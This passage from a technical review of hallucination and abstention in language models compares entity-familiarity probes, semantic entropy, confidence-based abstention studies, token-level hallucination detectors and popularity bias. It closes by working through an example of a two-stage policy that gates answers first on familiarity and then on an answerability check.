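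The comparison has other weaknesses. Judging by the error rates, the 80 invented entities counted as errors for the three models that never declined, which favours a probe trained to detect invented names. The models also gave few right answers. Qwen3 was usually right for only 7 of the 240 real entities, and PLLuM for 25. On real entities alone, semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.76–0.81 in all four models. The probe scored 0.72–0.91 in the three that never declined, but the difference between the two best methods wasn't statistically reliable in any model. The evidence therefore doesn't show that five samples are worth the extra computation, or that one reading of familiarity is enough.

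A good ranking would also not be enough to apply the rule, because p has to be a probability. The probe estimates the chance that a name is real. Its score was off by 0.41–0.64 on average when used as the chance that the answer would be wrong. Brzezinka reduced this to 0.06 or less by refitting the scores to the models' actual errors. But when a model is wrong 98% of the time, giving every question the same 2% chance of being answered correctly would also be accurate on average, and would not help choose which questions to answer.

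### Most of the models never declined

The four families differed much more in how often they declined than in whether a probe could read familiarity from them.

| Model | Declined, real entities | Declined, invented entities |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B | 0 of 1,200 answers | 0 of 400 answers |
| Gemma-4 12B | 533 of 1,200 | 246 of 400 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0 of 1,200 | 0 of 400 |
| PLLuM 12B | 0 of 1,200 | 0 of 400 |

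Gemma-4's refusals were mostly about people. It declined 58% of the time for real athletes, 64% for writers and 52% for musicians, but only 3% for cities. The one-sentence format may again have discouraged abstaining, but the probe separated real from invented names better in Bielik, which never declined, than in Gemma-4. A model can evidently encode whether a name is real without using that information to decide whether to answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses by default, and recognizing a name switches the refusal off. In a model with no similar mechanism, a weaker familiarity signal will not cause a refusal.

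Models can have the same problem when a question lacks information. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models on such questions. After training, Qwen3-Thinking detected the missing information in 77.8% of cases but abstained in only 63.6%.

### Evidence that models do act on confidence

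Some models do seem to use their confidence when they have an explicit option to abstain. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers. They recorded how much probability each model gave its chosen answer, then asked the same questions again with a fifth option, to abstain. They modelled the chance of abstaining as

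P(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β_C × confidence + β_D × difficulty)

where σ converts the sum into a probability and difficulty is based on how often GPT-4o got the question right across 20 runs. The confidence at which this chance is 50% is the model's implicit threshold. By the rule above, a model with a threshold of 0.4 behaves as if a wrong answer cost 0.67 points.

Confidence from the first round affected abstention about ten times as much as the alternatives the researchers tested, which included features of the question's text and how easily a search could find relevant material. The alternatives did not include name familiarity, so familiarity could still contribute to the confidence.

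Kumaran and colleagues also steered Gemma 3 27B towards higher confidence, which made it abstain less, and towards lower confidence, which made it abstain more. The pushes were only 1.5–6% of the activation's length, much smaller than those in the familiarity experiments on Gemma models, so they are less likely to have disrupted the model. However, the researchers built the direction from questions where the model strongly preferred an answer to the abstain option and questions where that preference was slight. The direction may therefore partly encode a preference for the abstain option itself, in which case the way it was built would almost guarantee that steering along it changes abstention.

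### Harnesses that act on a model's self-ratings

Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, studied a different decision, how much effort to spend on a problem. Nine models rated their chance of success from 0 to 1 before and after attempting each problem. The models were more accurate on problems they rated higher, but they did not consistently write longer reasoning for problems they rated lower.

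The researchers then built a harness, a program around the model that decides whether to accept an answer or ask the model to try again. It decides using a small classifier, fitted to 100 separate problems, that takes both ratings as input. If there are several attempts, the model picks one in a separate step. On 1,859 problems in science, coding and image-based reasoning, the harness raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 48.3% to 56.9%. Making four attempts at every problem and picking one gave 53.7% at almost twice the cost.

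It is unclear how much of the gain came from the ratings. On 100 of the problems, the harness scored 47.0%, while retrying at random with the same number of attempts scored 45.7%. With so few problems, the margin of error was about ten points either way.

Sonnet 4.6 was also the only one of the nine models whose ratings passed every check for both ranking and calibration. Gemini 3 Flash's first ratings did well at ranking its right answers above its wrong ones (AUROC 0.82) but were off by nearly 0.5 on average. Comparing such ratings directly with a threshold of 0.75 would lead to many wrong decisions about when to abstain, though fitting them to known results first would help.

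Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the components that affect whether the model answers or abstains, rather than relying on self-reports. The classifier chose correctly 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own preference did, and wrongly abstained 2.5 times less often. So the components seem to carry information that the model loses when it adds their contributions together. The study's unanswerable questions were not about facts the model hadn't learned, so the result may not extend to such questions.

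### Training the model itself

Developers can also train the model to abstain without a separate gate. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to refuse 1,000 questions it had answered wrongly and to give its original responses to 1,000 it had answered correctly. They made one version using only unassociated errors and another using only associated errors, which draw on a misleading link to the name. Each test group had 200 questions.

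| Trained to refuse | Refused, unassociated errors | Refused, associated errors | Refused, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassociated errors | 82% | 28% | 29.5% |
| Associated errors | 23.5% | 33% | not reported |

After training on unassociated errors, the model refused associated errors no more often than questions it had previously answered correctly. It had learned to distinguish questions for which it had no associations from the rest, which is roughly what a familiarity gate does. Training directly on associated errors hardly helped, and the model still answered two thirds of them.

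If the refusal rates in the first row held across the whole dataset and the other answers stayed the same, the model would go from 3,506 right answers and 8,787 wrong ones to about 2,470 right and 2,340 wrong. The associated share of its errors would rise from 16% to 43%. With c = 3, its average score would rise from −1.86 to −0.37 points per question, which is still below the score of 0 that a model would get by always abstaining.

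Park and colleagues trained models to judge their own knowledge and then tested whether this affected abstention. They created copies of a model with small random changes to the weights, scored each copy, and moved the weights towards those of the copies that scored best. If a copy said it knew the answer, it earned 2 points for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. If it said it did not know, it earned 1 point whether or not its answer was right, so it had no incentive to give wrong answers on purpose to make "I don't know" accurate.

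The training prompts never allowed the model to answer "I don't know". When the researchers tried a prompt that did on Qwen2.5 3B, the match between abstaining and being wrong rose from 59.9% to 78.1%. If every abstention counts as a match, which their description suggests, the share of wrong answers fell from 40% to 22%, while right answers rose from 35% to 41%. With a penalty of c = 1 point per wrong answer, the trained model would score 0.19 points per question, up from −0.05. At c = 3, it would still lose 0.25 points per question. Whether this model is useful without a further gate therefore depends on the penalty for a wrong answer.

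On the newly taught fictional facts, d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.65, so the trained judgment was informative there but still weak.

This kind of training usually needs labels that show which answers are right. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) tests a method that uses the model's own confidence instead, training it to abstain on facts where that confidence is low. The probability the model gives to its answers separates right from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73–0.86. The method would not train the model to abstain on confident errors, because it would treat them as correct.

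### Checking names as the model writes them

All these gates apply to a whole question, but a long answer can mix true details with invented ones. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to score each token as the model produces it. Their labels came from Claude 4 Sonnet, which searched the web for the names, dates and citations in models' answers and marked which ones it could support. When the researchers tested the labeling on Wikipedia passages with planted errors, it caught 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

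On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe detected unsupported details with an AUROC of 0.87, and a version that also adjusted the model's weights reached 0.90. Semantic entropy, adapted to long answers, scored 0.71. At a threshold where the second probe wrongly flagged 10% of supported details, it caught 72% of unsupported ones. In an answer with 90 supported details and 10 unsupported ones, it would flag about 9 supported details and 7 unsupported ones. That might be accurate enough for showing warnings in the margin, but not for deleting text automatically.

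The probes also worked almost as well on text from other models, with AUROCs usually within 0.02–0.04 of those for the model they were trained on. Because the probes had no access to the other models' retrieval, this suggests that they mostly detect something about the text, such as an implausible detail, rather than whether the model that wrote it had retrieved the fact.

Obeso and colleagues also used the scores to stop an answer as soon as one token's risk score passed a cut-off. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B normally attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stricter cut-offs made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. The researchers consider this impractical for most users. It could still be worthwhile when wrong answers would do serious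 harm.

### Familiarity first, answerability second

A two-stage policy would use familiarity to decide which questions the model may attempt, then apply an answerability check to the attempts. Brzezinka proposes using the probe for the first stage and sending unfamiliar names to search, but tested only how well the probe ranks entities and did not connect it to a search system.

An invented example shows why two stages could help. Suppose a model faces 1,000 questions, 400 about familiar names and 600 about unfamiliar ones. It would get 250 of the familiar-name questions right, but only 50 of the others. The answerability check passes 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones.

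| Policy | Right answers | Wrong answers | Points with c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 300 | 700 | −1,800 |
| Familiarity only | 250 | 150 | −200 |
| Answerability check only | 240 | 140 | −180 |
| Familiarity, then the check | 200 | 30 | +110 |

The check alone does badly because right answers about unfamiliar names are rare. It passes 40 of them along with 110 wrong ones. If the check requires five sampled answers, using both stages also reduces the number of answers the model must generate from 5,000 to 2,000.

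But the two-stage policy still gives up all 50 right answers about unfamiliar names, including any about Roy Sullivan and lightning. A better policy would treat familiarity as a starting estimate and update it with the result of the check:

odds after the check = odds before × (share of right answers passed ÷ share of wrong answers passed)

The check multiplies the odds of being right by 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. For familiar names, the odds rise from 250:150, or 1.7, to 6.7, a probability of 0.87. For unfamiliar names, they rise from 50:550, or 0.09, to 0.36, a probability of 0.27. The rule with c = 3 requires odds of at least 3, so the check would have to multiply the odds by 33 for an unfamiliar name, but by only 1.8 for a familiar one. The policy should therefore require stronger evidence of answerability when a name is unfamiliar, but it need not rule out an answer. If search is available, it can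 handle the questions that fail.

This calculation assumes that the check is equally informative for familiar and unfamiliar names. If a correctness probe works partly by detecting familiarity, the policy would count familiarity twice. Developers should measure the factor separately for each group before relying on it.

### Errors that pass both checks

A question about an obscure dentist named Michael Jordan would wrongly pass the first stage, because the name is familiar even though the person isn't. It might also pass the second stage if the model consistently retrieved facts about the basketball player. Associated hallucinations, such as the false claim that Obama was born in Chicago, can pass both stages as well.

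The popularity of a possible answer can also mislead a model, and a familiarity check on the subject would not detect this. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions and varied how popular the wrong options were, measured by Wikipedia page views. When the right choice was "None of the above", 22 open models picked it 11% of the time on average and the most popular name 34% of the time.

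That contrast exaggerates the effect of popularity. The two obscure names must have received the remaining 55%, or about 27% each, so the models chose the popular name only moderately more often than either obscure one. The models mainly avoided "None of the above", but how often they chose it varied widely. On one set of questions, Qwen2.5 7B chose it 3% of the time and DeepSeek-V2-Lite 69%.

The next table shows accuracy when the wrong options were chosen at random, when all were more popular than the right answer, and when all were less popular.

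| Model | Random wrong options | More popular | Less popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 44.9% | 45.5% | 44.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 65.1% | 58.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 55.4% | 64.6% |

Popular wrong options lowered the two stronger models' scores by about seven points but made no real difference to Llama's. Abdallah and colleagues also report that when all the wrong options were more popular than the right answer, 99.8% of errors in five models went to a more popular option. The test nearly guarantees that result, because it offered no less popular option to choose. On questions that these models had already answered correctly without any options, they chose the right option only 52% of the time. This suggests that having the fact is not enough to choose the right option, but without the same figure for random wrong options, it does not show that popularity was the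 cause.

A model can also have every fact it needs and fail to use the decisive one. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, described a scientist in terms that fitted two candidates, then added a fact that ruled one out. One question asks whether a physicist who did not formulate special relativity is Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. The mention of relativity can make a model more likely to answer Einstein, even though the question excludes him. Across eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, error rates on 2,925 questions ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%.

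In many of these cases, the model answered correctly when Hu and colleagues asked about the deciding fact on its own. Both names are familiar and the fact is retrievable, so a two-stage policy would let the model answer unless the second check accounted for how the facts fit together. A separate question about one fact is easier because it points the model directly to that fact, but a simple answerability check would work the same way.

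For associated errors, Cheang and colleagues recommend comparing the answer with an outside source. A familiarity gate searches for obscure names and relies on the model's memory for famous ones, so it would skip this comparison for most of the questions that produce associated errors. A system that can run only a limited number of searches should therefore reserve some for confident answers about famous people, especially where a wrong answer would do more harm.
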